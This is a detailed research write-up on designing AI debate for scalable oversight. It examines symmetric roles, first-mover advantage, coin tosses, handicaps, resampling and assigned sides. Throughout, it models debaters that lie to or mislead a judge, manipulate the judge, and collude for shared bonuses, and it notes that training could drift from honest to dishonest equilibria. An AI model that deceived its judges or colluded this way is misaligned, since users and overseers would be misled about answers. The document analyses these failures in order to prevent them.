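Researchers use "symmetric" for several properties of a debate. It can mean that the debaters are equally able, which self-play ensures by giving both the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Their roles can still be unequal, just as moving first gives White an advantage in chess between equally strong players.

Symmetry can also mean that a coin toss decides who answers first. Both debaters have the same chance of winning before the toss, but one has the advantage after it. The word sometimes describes what the debaters do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the debaters in much of the experimental work symmetric because they have the same task and are "distinguished only by which debater speaks first". In the strict form of this symmetry, both debaters have identical moves within the same debate, so neither answers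 first. Designers can instead keep the roles different and add a handicap to the score so that each role wins equally often.

The example with three possible answers shows how much these differ. A beats B 80 percent of the time and A beats C 90 percent, and unless the debaters answer together, the second may not copy the first:

| Design | Alice's expected win rate before the debate | Win rate of whoever answers first |
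|---|---|---|
| Equal ability, Alice always answers first | 80% | 80% |
| Equal ability, coin toss for who answers first | 50% | 80% |
| Both answer at the same moment and may agree | 50% | no such role |
| Handicap for whoever answers first | 50% | 50% |

The second row is the most likely to mislead, because the overall win rate in self-play is always 50 percent and so doesn't show the 80 percent. The debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* show the same effect for speaking order. With the model GPT-OSS, the agent that opened the discussion won 66 percent of the time, whether it argued for or against. If every debate had a winner and each side opened half of them, each side would have won 50 percent overall.

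Win rates by role can also help detect manipulation of the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater that learns to manipulate the judge might suddenly start to win every time it plays first.

### Why a symmetric game is worth one half

Write u(s, t) for Alice's chance of winning when she uses strategy s and Bob uses strategy t. A strategy can include random choices. If swapping the players changes nothing but their names, then

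u(s, t) = 1 − u(t, s).

When both use the same strategy, this becomes u(s, s) = 1 − u(s, s), so u(s, s) = ½. Whatever strategy one debater picks, the other might pick it too, so neither Alice nor Bob can guarantee more than ½.

The last step uses the minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games. In a finite game, the most Alice can guarantee herself equals the least Bob can hold her to, and this number is the value of the game. Alice can guarantee herself at most ½, and Bob can hold her to no less than ½, so the value is ½.

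### Answering at the same moment

With simultaneous moves, Alice and Bob each make a statement having seen only the statements from earlier steps. If this applies to their opening answers, neither can take an answer away from the other. In the three-answer example, where B beats C 70 percent of the time and a coin toss decides ties, Alice's win rates are:

| | Bob answers A | Bob answers B | Bob answers C |
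|---|---|---|---|
| Alice answers A | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Alice answers B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Alice answers C | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Alice does best by answering A whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. Both have an incentive to give the best answer and neither has to lie, but their identical answers then provide little training signal.

Suppose there are three possible answers, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80 percent of the time. If the debaters answer in turn, the second can pick the answer that beats the first debater's and win 80 percent of the time. If they answer simultaneously, no single answer is best, so at equilibrium both choose among the three at random with equal probability. Each then wins half the time, but the user gets an answer picked at random.

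This need to randomise is one drawback of simultaneous moves. When players take turns and see everything, there is a best move at each point, but when they move at the same time, the best strategy may be to choose randomly among several moves. Irving and colleagues expected such a game to be noisier or harder to learn.

In the 2020 discussion, Kovařík suggested two options. The weaker one was to let the second debater copy the first debater's answer for a draw. The other was to have both debaters answer simultaneously but take turns making arguments.

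Both versions lead to two best answers if the debaters can always find them. Suppose, however, that each debater finds A on its own only 60 percent of the time and otherwise thinks of B, but can recognise A as better when it sees it. If Alice answers first and Bob may copy, the result is:

- Alice finds A in 60 percent of debates. Bob copies it and wins half.
- Alice names B in the other 40 percent. Bob finds A in 60 percent of these and wins 80 percent of the time. In the rest he copies B and wins half.

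Bob wins about 57 percent overall. The draw rule stops Alice from doing better than one half, but Bob still benefits from seeing her answer. This part of the game is symmetric only if both debaters answer at the same time.

Simultaneous arguments would also remove the turn-order advantage. But neither debater could respond to a statement until the next round, and the final statements on both sides would go unanswered. Because both debaters could save an unsupported claim for the end, the game would be fair to them without helping the judge.

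### Two debates with the roles swapped

The second remedy is to hold two debates on each question. Alice answers first in one and Bob in the other, and the judge decides who did better overall. In the three-answer example with no copying, Alice takes A in the first debate and leaves Bob with B. They swap answers in the second, so each can expect to win one of the two debates.

Whoever answers first still wins 80 percent of the time. Each debater defends the best answer once and a worse one once, so swapping roles divides the lying equally between them without reducing it.

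The judge also has to read twice as much, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, and may learn little about which debater is better. If the two verdicts are independent, Alice wins both debates 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), Bob wins both 16 percent of the time, and they win one each the other 68 percent.

When two debaters swap sides and each wins once, the probabilities the judge gives to each verdict can still show who did better. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses these probabilities in a tournament where the rules assign the sides. Each match has four configurations, which vary who defends the correct answer and who speaks first. Each player's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge model gives to their side, and the higher score wins. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 85 percent chance of being correct when Alice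 defends it and a 75 percent chance when Bob does. Each has won one debate, but Alice's probabilities are 0.85 and 0.25, while Bob's are 0.15 and 0.75. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives Alice 0.21 and Bob 0.11, so Alice wins.

In a free-answer debate, the judge should not be more lenient with a debater whose answer was harder to defend. If Alice could get full credit for defending C skilfully, she would have no reason to look for A.

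Swapping makes a comparison between two models fairer, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a position. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro and colleagues had each debater argue both sides and open the debate at least once. When the models took turns speaking, the second debater's estimated win rate was still above 50 percent in every pairing, and in several pairings the difference was too large to be explained by chance.

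### A handicap, as in Go

In the board game Go, moving first is an advantage, so the second player receives extra points, called komi. Irving and colleagues give the figure as 6.5 points and suggest doing the same in debate. The judge would then have to give a score instead of just naming a winner, and the researchers were unsure how to ask people for such scores.

Suppose the judge scores each debate by how far the first debater is ahead, and this margin follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The first debater wins when the margin is above zero, which happens 69 percent of the time. If the designers subtract a handicap of 0.5 from each margin, the mean margin becomes zero and each role wins half the time.

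If the first debater always has the better answer, the handicap raises the worse answer's win rate from 31 to 50 percent. A user who accepted the winner's answer would then do no better than tossing a coin. The designers can avoid this by applying the handicap only to the rewards and using the original margin to choose between the answers.

The handicap only slightly weakens the first debater's incentive to give the best answer. If Alice gave a worse answer, Bob would take the best one, and her average margin would fall to −0.5 before the handicap and −1 after it. With the handicap, her win rate would fall from 50 to 16 percent, a loss of 34 percentage points. Without it, her win rate would fall from 69 to 31 percent, a loss of 38 points.

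The rules must still forbid copying. If Bob repeated Alice's answer, the margin would average zero before the handicap, and the handicap would give him a 69 percent chance of winning.

A single handicap also fits some questions badly. Suppose the first debater's average margin is 0.9 on half the questions, where one answer is clearly best, and 0.1 on the other half, where the two best answers are close. With a handicap of 0.5, the first debater wins 66 percent of the time on the clear questions and 34 percent on the close ones. Each role still wins half of all debates. To set the right handicap for each question, the designers would need to know how much better the best answer is than the second best, which they hoped to learn from the debate.

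Irving and colleagues note that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can replace graded scores if the noise is large enough relative to the advantage. Designers can estimate the size of the first debater's advantage if it wins 69 verdicts out of 100, but if it wins all 100, they know only that the advantage is large.

Graded scores also give a losing debater less reason to take risks. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind benefits from risky moves, such as a misleading claim that usually makes their position worse but occasionally wins the debate. A second debater who has to defend a worse answer starts out behind. If the judge instead gives Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score, a risky move that lowers a debater's average score no longer helps them.

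### The OpenAI rules of 2019

Barnes and colleagues also wanted a symmetric debate, but to solve a different problem. In their physics debates, the dishonest debater would often break the question down in a misleading way, using claims that might each be true but together led to the wrong answer. If it did this convincingly, the honest debater could only criticise. Debates seemed to go worse this way than when the honest debater presented the constructive argument and the dishonest one was left to criticise. This is an impression from practice debates, and they gave no win rates for it.

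Hubinger had also warned them about imbalances between attack and defence, a known problem in policy debate, a form of competitive debating. They were worried about moving first or last as well. Their rules therefore had both debaters move simultaneously, make a constructive argument and attack the other's argument. A round went as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other an objection to it. Both write a short argument of two to four supporting claims at the same time.
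2. Both then add objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. If no challenged objection is left, or the debate has reached its maximum depth, the judge decides the whole debate on the last round.

Each round narrows the dispute, as in the count of primes below a million, until the judge can check what is left.

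These rules give the debaters nearly identical moves, but the designers did not want them to win equally often. In the experiments, one debater defended the correct answer, and the designers wanted judges to identify that answer more than 90 percent of the time. To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Shah pointed to this write-up in the 2020 discussion when recommending a symmetric game. Demski replied that its concerns about symmetry were quite different from the ones Demski had raised. The three-answer example shows the difference. Suppose Alice answers first and takes A, so Bob must choose something else. Under the OpenAI rules, Bob can build a case for B and attack the case for A, but he still has the worse answer. If the two debaters instead answered simultaneously and only Alice could build a case, there would be no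 answer-first advantage. But Bob could only criticise, which is the problem that worried Barnes and colleagues.

### Measuring the error instead of the win rate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models a debate in which both debaters know the true state of the world and answer simultaneously. Kovařík and Ryan Carey note that the model could also let one debater see the other's answer first. After answering, the debaters take turns arguing, and the judge can check one fact. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome of the debate. The debate error is the distance between this outcome and the true answer.

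If a coin toss decides who argues first, the choice of answers is a symmetric zero-sum game, so neither debater can expect to do better than the other. Kovařík and Carey therefore judge a design by how large the debate error can be when both debaters play as well as possible, rather than by its win rates.

They study this in a simplified debate where the world is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1. Each debater reveals a fixed number of features, always truthfully, and the judge forms the best estimate it can from what it has seen. If Alice answers a₁ and Bob answers a₂, her score is

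|estimate − a₂| − |estimate − a₁|,

and Bob's is the opposite. Each debater wants the estimate to end up closer to its own answer.

The debater who argues last has an advantage, because it can choose its final feature after seeing all the others. Let L be the final estimate if the last debater wants it low, and H the final estimate if the last debater wants it high. When a coin toss decides the order, all answers between L and H are equally good, and better than any answer outside that range.

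Suppose L is 0.3 and H is 0.7, and Alice answers 0.7 while Bob answers 0.3. If Alice argues last, she brings the estimate to 0.7 and scores 0.4. If Bob argues last, he brings it to 0.3 and scores 0.4. Over many coin tosses they score the same, but the toss decides who wins each debate. If the true answer is 0.5, the outcome is wrong by 0.2 either way. More generally, the largest error that optimal play can produce is at least half the gap between L and H.

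Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order of argument changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Assigning the roles by coin toss makes the game fair on average, but designers should still record how often each role wins, because a large difference suggests that the judge's verdicts may be unreliable.

A debate can have no order effect and still be inaccurate. Kovařík and Carey describe a class of questions that can be illustrated with four switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The question is whether an odd number of them are on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each debater may reveal three switches. Until the judge has seen all four, it has no reason to prefer either answer, so its estimate stays at 0.5. Neither debater can reveal all four alone, and a debater who benefits from the judge's uncertainty can refuse to reveal the remaining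 switch.

The only optimal answer is therefore 0.5, even though both debaters know that the truth is 0 or 1. If Alice gave the true answer while Bob said 0.5, she would lose half a point. L and H are both 0.5, so the order of argument makes no difference and the debaters score the same, but the debate error is always 0.5.

The same question can also produce a very large order effect. Suppose all four switches are on, but the judge expects nearly every switch to be off. Each switch a debater reveals then swings the judge's estimate from one extreme to the other, and whoever argues last determines the final estimate. The rule about reversing the order would detect this failure but miss the one where both debaters answer 0.5.

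### Two liars also win half each

The proof that a symmetric game has a value of one half uses the equation u(s, s) = ½, which holds for any strategy s. Each debater wins half the time whether both argue honestly for the best answer, both give the same worse answer, or both mislead the judge equally well. A training run could therefore move from honest debaters to dishonest ones without changing the win rates.

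To tell these cases apart, the designers need to know how often an honest debater beats a liar. Self-play doesn't measure this when both copies are honest or both are lying. Irving and colleagues measured it in their image experiment by making one debater honest and the other a liar, which they could do because they already knew what each image showed.

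## How keeping the answers apart can make both debaters lie

Debaters who answer at the same moment may well give the same answer. In the 2020 discussion, Demski expected this both early in training, when the debaters are copies of one neural network and respond to the question in the same way, and later, when both have converged. Identical answers give the network little to learn from, so Demski looked for a way to make them differ. If one debater chooses first, the second probably has to lie. If the rules push the answers apart without favouring either debater, both are probably lying, because the rules move each of them away from the best answer. Demski saw no workable way to make free-answer debate symmetric and preferred to assign the debaters sides.

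Two lying debaters would cause more trouble than one. When only the second debater lies, a user can still take the first debater's answer, and a judge can correctly assume that at least one debater is honest. Lying would also be harder to penalize. In the later post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski imagined a tool that could detect when a network was working out how to mislead people. Punishing what the tool found might stop ordinary debate from making any progress, because one debater has to lie. Designers could exempt the second debater if only that debater had to lie, but if the rules push both to lie, punishing either one works against the rules.

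### Do copies of one network always agree?

Researchers who train teams of cooperating agents study a similar problem in the XOR game. Two players each choose one of two actions, and both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that players can learn to choose different actions every time if they have separate policies (rules for choosing actions), but not if they share one. If a shared policy picks one of the actions with probability p and the players choose independently, their actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

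Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, found that standard methods levelled off at about this rate. Their own method succeeded every time. Each agent draws a random number and shows it to the others, and ranking the numbers lets the agents take different roles.

Two copies of a network therefore have the same probabilities but may give different answers. How often they agree early on depends on how strongly the network already favors one answer. Copies of a network that gives ten answers equally often would disagree in 90 percent of debates, compared with about 10 percent if the network gives a single answer 95 percent of the time.

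Demski doubted that adding randomness would solve this, because random noise contains no information about the question and the network might soon learn to ignore it. The cooperative experiments give this doubt some indirect support. When Patil and colleagues replaced their random ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, the agents won none of their games. But those agents shared a reward, so the result may not hold for debaters.

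The designers could also tell each copy which debater it is. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can learn a different policy for each agent if its input identifies the agent. Debater one could then learn to say Alaska and debater two to say Bali. But if the labels never changed, debater one would always have the better answer.

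The simplified debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, where the debaters reveal features of the world, supports the prediction of late agreement. If a question depends on no more features than one debater may reveal, either debater can show the judge everything relevant. The true answer is then the only optimal one, so both give it. The designers want this agreement, but an outside observer can't distinguish it from agreement between two copies that share a mistake.

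### One liar is enough if a coin decides who lies

In the 2020 discussion, Demski gave no calculation for the claim that both debaters would lie. The derivation and model below are new illustrations.

Suppose the two answers always differ and the debaters are interchangeable, so that swapping Alice and Bob leaves every probability unchanged. Let P be the probability that Alice holds the best answer. Bob's probability is then also P. They can't both hold it in the same debate, so

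P + P ≤ 1, which means P ≤ ½.

Each debater therefore holds a worse answer in at least half of all debates. Tossing a coin to decide who answers first makes it exactly half if the first debater always finds the best answer. Alice then gives the best answer on heads and Bob gives it on tails, so P is one half. Every debate has exactly one liar, so symmetry alone does not force both debaters to lie.

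Demski may have had a stricter symmetry in mind, in which no single debate favours either debater, but identical debaters can't satisfy that condition and also guarantee different answers. Patil and colleagues prove that the probability of identical players all choosing different actions equals the probability that they can agree on an order by drawing and sharing random bits. If two debaters draw ten bits each, they get the same string about once in a thousand times. Otherwise, the debater with the higher string can go first. Any rule that reliably gets different answers from identical debaters therefore needs something like a coin toss, and the designers can let the winner have the best answer.

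The debaters can still answer simultaneously. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that if agents acting independently all see the same random signal, they can always choose opposite actions, with each agent taking each action half the time. If the signal were a coin flip, Alice would say Alaska and Bob would say Bali on heads, and they would swap on tails, without either needing to see the other's answer.

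In the XOR game, both players want their actions to differ, but a debater who loses the toss would rather copy the other's answer unless the rules penalize copying. In the earlier example, where A beats B 80 percent of the time, Bob would accept the toss and defend B if both debaters got nothing for giving the same answer.

The toss matters even with the penalty for matching answers. Without the toss, if both debaters follow the same strategy, the equilibrium is to give A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Their answers then match in 68 percent of debates, and each debater's average reward is only 0.16, compared with 0.5 with the toss. Both give B in just 4 percent of debates, so the penalty need not make both debaters lie very often.

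### A bonus that moves both debaters

Demski's prediction does come true in the following model. The possible answers lie on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, and the best answer is 0. The question might be when to travel, with 0 as the best date. Alice answers a and Bob answers b at the same moment. Alice's reward is

1/2 + (b² − a²) + L|a − b|,

and Bob's is the same with a and b swapped. The part 1/2 + (b² − a²) is Alice's chance of winning, which is above one half when her answer is closer to 0 than Bob's. The last term is a bonus that both debaters earn for giving different answers, and L sets its size.

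Suppose L is 0.2 and Alice's answer, a, is above Bob's. As she raises a, her reward changes at the rate −2a + L, so it is highest at a = L/2, or +0.1. By the same reasoning, Bob does best at −0.1. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, as is the same pair with the names swapped. Each debater wins half the debates, but both are lying, because they know that the best answer is 0.

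Alice does better by lying. If she moved to the honest answer, 0, while Bob stayed at −0.1, her chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent, but her bonus would fall by more, from 0.04 to 0.02. The two answers move closer to 0 as L shrinks. They are ±0.05 when L is 0.1 and ±0.01 when L is 0.02, and both debaters give the best answer when L is 0.

At this equilibrium, one debater moves up from 0 and the other moves down. Identical copies can't coordinate this without a label or a shared coin flip. If both use the same strategy, each picks an answer uniformly at random between −L/2 and L/2. In that case, if Alice moves from 0 to a, her expected bonus rises by exactly a², which cancels the fall in her chance of winning. Both debaters still lie almost every time, and when L is 0.2 their answers are on average 0.05 from the best one.

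The designers could get the same gap of 0.2 by tossing a coin to decide which debater gives the best answer, at 0, and which gives the answer at 0.2. The average distance from the best answer would again be 0.1, but one debater would be honest, and that debater would win 54 percent of the time.

In this model, a debater whose answer is 0.1 away from the best loses only one percentage point against an opponent who answers 0. The scoring rule in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* penalizes the same error more, because a debater's score falls in direct proportion to the distance between its answer and the judge's final estimate. If that estimate is 0, Alice's score with the bonus added is |b| − |a| + L|a − b|. For any L below 1, moving away from 0 lowers her score by more than the bonus can raise it, so both debaters answer 0 despite the bonus. For any L above 1, they choose answers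 at opposite ends of the line.

Whether a small bonus makes both debaters lie therefore depends on the question. On a holiday question with several nearly equal answers, a small bonus would be enough to change both debaters' answers. If the question asked for a count of primes and the judge was good, a small bonus would have no effect, though a large one could make both debaters give wrong totals.

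The damage is also greater when the judge is less accurate. Suppose Alice's chance of winning is 1/2 + k(b² − a²), where k measures how well the judge tells better answers from worse ones. The equilibrium answers are then ±L/(2k). With the same bonus of 0.2, lowering k from 1 to 0.25 moves the answers from ±0.1 to ±0.4, most of the way to the ends of the line.

The game is also no longer zero-sum, because both debaters earn the bonus. At the equilibrium with L at 0.2, each receives 0.54. If they agreed to go to opposite ends of the line, each would still win half the debates but would receive 0.70. Irving and colleagues had rejected shared rewards for honesty because such rewards encourage collusion, and a shared reward for disagreement has the same weakness.

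### What the network learns from a draw

The designers could avoid all this by letting the debaters agree. That would weaken the training signal, the differences in reward from which the network learns, but the debaters would still have an incentive to find the best answer. If A beats B 70 percent of the time, as in the report's first table of win rates, and both debaters are saying B, a debater that switches to A raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

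But this incentive affects training only when the network's two copies give different answers. If the network gives A with probability p, that happens in 2p(1 − p) of debates. The simplest policy-gradient training makes a choice more likely when its reward is higher than usual. The average push towards A is then 0.2 × p(1 − p), which is 0.05 when p is one half and about 0.002 when p is 1 percent. A network that gives the wrong answer 99 percent of the time therefore gets a push about 25 times weaker than one that gives each answer half the time.

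Kosoy thought it was less of a problem for both debaters to give the same answer. Kosoy proposed rewarding each debater with p₁ − p₂, the judge's probability for its answer minus the judge's probability for its opponent's. If both say Bali and the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.4, both receive zero. If Alice says Alaska instead and the judge gives it 0.8, she receives 0.4. Since rewards can range from −1 to 1, Kosoy saw no reason for a learning algorithm to settle at zero when it could keep trying answers it doesn't usually give.

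This is a good reply to the claim that agreement removes the incentive to improve, but it doesn't address the slow learning, because a network that is sure of its answer rarely tries another. Kosoy also accepted that when the answers match, neither debater has a reason to look for faults in them. Suppose both say Bali and Bob then realises that the passport won't arrive in time. If he says so, the judge might lower both probabilities from 0.4 to 0.1, and he would still receive zero. To gain from the passport problem, he would have had to notice it before he answered.

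### Drawing again until the answers differ

Rohin Shah's first suggestion in the 2020 discussion was rejection sampling. If the debaters give the same answer, the designers discard the pair and either draw new answers or move on to another question. A person or an automated model can decide whether two answers are the same. This method rewards neither debater for moving off the best answer. The debate goes ahead when one copy happens to give an answer that it gives less often.

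To see the cost, suppose only two answers exist and each debater gives the best one 95 percent of the time. The answers differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 of draws, or 9.5 percent, so it takes about 10.5 draws to get one usable debate. The number grows quickly as the debaters become more consistent:

| How often each debater gives the best answer | Share of pairs that differ | Draws per usable debate |
|---|---|---|
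| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 32% | 3.1 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 99% | 2% | 50.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | about 500 |

Each draw needs only two opening answers, with no arguments and no verdict. Ten draws may take little time compared with how long a person spends judging one debate.

With two possible answers, every usable pair contains the better answer and the worse one, and each debater gets each side half the time. Resampling therefore has the same effect as the coin toss, and one debater lies in each debate. The debater with the worse answer is lying because its own network gives the other answer 95 percent of the time.

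With more than two possible answers, some usable pairs leave out the best one. If the network gives the best answer, A, 95 percent of the time, B 3 percent and C 2 percent, about 1 percent of usable debates are between B and C. Earlier in training, it might give A only 10 percent of the time, B 60 percent and C 30 percent, and two thirds of usable debates would then be between B and C. Many of these debaters would be mistaken rather than lying, because the network has not yet learned that A is better.

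Shah thought that if almost all the answers were the same, training was probably finished. Demski replied that agreement is weak evidence of good answers, since copies of one network can also agree early in training. The numbers of draws in the table are the same for a network that gives the *worse* answer 95 or 99 percent of the time. If the designers move on to a new question when the copies agree, the network gets no training on the questions where its copies share a mistake. Demski thought it was better to stay on the same question, but this might take a great many draws.

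Demski also worried that training would remove the variety that resampling needs. The right answer might be too rare, most other answers might be far worse than the usual one, and the debaters might not yet be able to defend the right answer when it came up.

For example, suppose the network gives B 90 percent of the time, a better answer A 0.1 percent, and many different worse answers the rest of the time. About 19 percent of pairs differ, but A appears in only about 1 percent of those. In most of the others, B beats something worse. If the network learns that unusual answers lose in general, it will give fewer of them, and A will become rarer. If it learns about each answer separately, A can still become more common, because it wins most of its debates when its defender argues well. The discussion included no experiment showing which a large network would do.

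Resampling also relies on the better answer winning more often. Demski noted in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that if the defender of a worse answer could draw on average by continuing to attack, honesty would be only a very weak equilibrium, and debaters would have no particular reason to be honest or dishonest. In the example where A beats B 70 percent of the time, that rate would fall to 50 percent. Resampling would still supply debates between different answers, but the network could not learn from them which answer was better.

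### Reweighting and a temporary bonus

Shah's second suggestion was importance sampling. The designers sample answers so that the two in a pair differ more often, then correct for this by weighting each result. The weight is the probability that the network would have produced that pair itself, divided by the pair's probability under the new sampling method.

In the example where the debaters give the best answer 95 percent of the time, the designers could always have one debater argue for A and the other for B, and toss a coin to decide who gets which. The network would have produced "Alice A, Bob B" 4.75 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.05). It now comes up 50 percent of the time, so its weight is 0.0475/0.5, or 0.095. "Alice B, Bob A" gets the same weight. In a thousand debates without any resampling, about 95 would have different answers and count in full. With importance sampling, all thousand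 have different answers and each counts for 0.095. The average update to the network is the same, but it depends less on how a few debates happen to turn out.

Shah noted that this works only if the designers can calculate the network's original probability of giving any answer. A language model assigns a probability to every exact text, but "Alaska" and "a trip to Alaska" are the same answer in different words, so the designers would have to add up or estimate the probabilities of all its wordings. They also need a way to find the rare answer. Demski had overlooked importance sampling when objecting to resampling. After Shah pointed this out, Demski agreed and thought some version would probably work.

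Shah thought early agreement was an exploration problem that simple machine-learning methods could probably solve. One such method is an entropy bonus, which rewards a debater for spreading probability over several answers. The designers phase it out during training. Unlike the bonus in the model above, it doesn't depend on how close the debater's answer is to its opponent's.

The difference affects how often both debaters lie. Suppose again that A beats B 70 percent of the time, and let T be the size of the entropy bonus. At equilibrium, each debater gives A with odds of e^(0.2/T) to 1. When T is 0.2, each gives A about 73 percent of the time. Both give A in 53 percent of debates, one gives B in 39 percent, and both give B in 7 percent. When T falls to 0.05, each gives A about 98 percent of the time, and both give B in about 3 of every 10,000 debates. The entropy bonus therefore produces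 many debates with different answers but few in which both debaters lie.

It is hard to decide how quickly to phase out the bonus. If it shrinks before the network has tried A often enough, both copies may settle on B. If it stays too long, the debaters keep giving answers they already know to be worse. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists "exploration guarantees" among the open requirements for debate to solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right training objective. Shah's methods make training more likely to try the better answer, but they do not guarantee it.

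## Assigning the sides, or giving each debater its own question

Assigning each debater an answer stops them from competing for the best one. Kosoy had always pictured debate as one agent arguing for yes and the other for no. Demski liked the idea of using only multiple-choice questions and assigning each debater a position. Two copies of a network then never give the same answer, so the designers don't need to find a way to make their answers differ.

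### An even chance until the sides are known

Suppose the question is whether a traveller's passport will arrive in time for a trip, and the true answer is yes. The debater arguing for yes wins 80 percent of the time, and a coin toss decides which debater that is. Before the toss, Alice's expected win rate is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

and so is Bob's. After the toss, one of them has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other has 20 percent.

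The designers want this gap to be as wide as possible. The judge is right whenever the true side wins, so the true side's win rate is also the judge's accuracy. If each side still won half the time after the toss, the judge would be no more accurate than chance. The 80 percent is close to the 78.5 percent that *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports for AI judges with human personas.

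Demski thought that assigned sides greatly reduced the problem of an honest judge who trusts the first debater, since nobody answers first. But the judge must not be able to guess the true side in some other way. If yes were the true answer to 90 percent of the training questions, a judge who noticed would start at odds of 9 to 1 for yes. A criticism of yes with a likelihood ratio of five would only lower its probability to 64 percent, so the judge would still favor yes. The designers can avoid this by reversing a random half of the questions, for example by asking whether the passport will arrive too late.

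Questions with more than two options need more debates. In one of the physics problems that Barnes and colleagues used, a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, and the possible answers are that the water level falls, stays the same or rises. If the designers don't know the answer and pick two of the three options at random, a third of their debates will leave out the right one. They could instead hold a debate for every pair. If the right option won each of its debates 80 percent of the time and the verdicts were independent, it would win both 64 percent of the time.

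### The cost of assigning a falsehood

In a yes/no debate with assigned sides, one debater always has to defend a false answer and can only try to make it more convincing. In the free-answer game of Irving and colleagues, that debater could switch to the best answer.

Demski therefore thought it no longer made sense to speak of a truth-telling equilibrium. Success instead depends on whether debaters usually expose false claims convincingly, given enough time. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the same network practises both sides and may improve more at defending falsehoods than at exposing them.

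Demski still saw value in the version of debate Kosoy had in mind, because the AI system can search for arguments that would convince people but that people could not have found themselves. Each debater guards against misleading arguments or replies from the other.

A coin toss now decides each debater's opening answer, so the user also can't just accept that answer without having somebody judge the debate.

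How much this matters depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. Suppose they are random, and the true side has an 80 percent chance of winning on every question. Free-answer debaters who know the truth would both learn to give it, so the user would always get the right answer. With assigned sides, a user who relies on one verdict would be wrong a fifth of the time, or about a tenth of the time by taking the majority of three independent debates. If the judge is instead always wrong about the same fifth of the questions, repeating the debate would not help, and free-answer debaters who knew which questions these were would learn to give false answers to them.

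Assigned sides also rule out the general penalty for lying that Demski imagined in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The designers can't exempt the dishonest debater from the penalty, because they don't know which debater that is when they can't answer the question themselves. A tool that could identify the dishonest debater would also reveal which answer the network believes, so the designers might then have little need for the debate.

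Present-day models may not keep defending a false claim unless the rules require it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned a true statement and the other a false one. Because developers had trained the model to be truthful, the researchers expected that both copies might end up arguing for the same position in different words. To keep the two sides apart, they required each debater to argue consistently from a broader stance, which for the false side meant a bigger falsehood than the one under debate. For example, a debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

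### Questions that deserve "it depends"

Demski also passed on an objection from Misha Yagudin, who argued that yes/no questions are never really so simple. Too many complex questions have answers such as "it depends" or "both are wrong". The most useful answer may point out a mistaken or vague assumption in the question, which neither assigned side can do. If the designers insist on yes or no, the debaters may spend their time arguing about what the question means.

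Some evidence supports Yagudin. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics questions with one clearly right answer, but while preparing dishonest arguments, they realised that several promising questions were ambiguous and that there was a reasonable case for another answer. This can easily happen with the ice cube question, because the water level stays the same when the cube melts in fresh water but rises slightly in salt water.

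Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions and dropped any on which one of their models changed sides when they reworded it, which left 145. These changes may partly show that the models had no firm view, but they also suggest that a forced choice can depend heavily on the wording.

Barnes and colleagues hoped they could often fix a question by changing its set-up. Adding "fresh" settles the ice cube question, but this approach works less well for a question like "Are viruses alive?" A reader who raised that example in a comment on their write-up argued that people have dealt with it by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. A judge could call such a debate a tie, but many debates might then end in ties from which the user learns very little. And if the question is which of two actions to take, the user still has to choose after a tie.

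The designers could add "it depends" as an option and assign it to a debater. But nearly every answer depends on something, so the judge would need a rule for when to accept it. A sensible rule might require the debater to name a condition that the question leaves open and show that the answer changes with it. Under this rule, the debater could argue that the answer depends on whether the water is salty, but not that it depends on how you define water.

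A better reply to Yagudin is to debate a proposed answer instead of the user's original question. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes training copies of an AI system to argue yes and no on any answer. If a model proposes "Bali, provided the passport arrives by June", one debater argues that this is a good answer and the other argues that it is not. The answer can include whatever qualifications it needs, and the sides are still assigned. Yagudin's objection is therefore strong against restricting users to yes/no questions, but weaker against assigning sides.

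However, something still has to write the proposed answer. If the designers reward the writer when the judge says yes, it has a reason to look for good answers, but also for answers that only sound good. The judge also has to decide how good an answer must be to get a yes, because the debate no longer compares Bali with a rival destination.

### Two unrelated claims

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed giving each debater a different question. The judge would then decide which debater was more persuasive. Demski, who described the proposal in the 2020 discussion, asked why debaters should have to give different answers to one question when they could answer two, but warned that Garrabrant had a different motivation and that the original version might be more complex.

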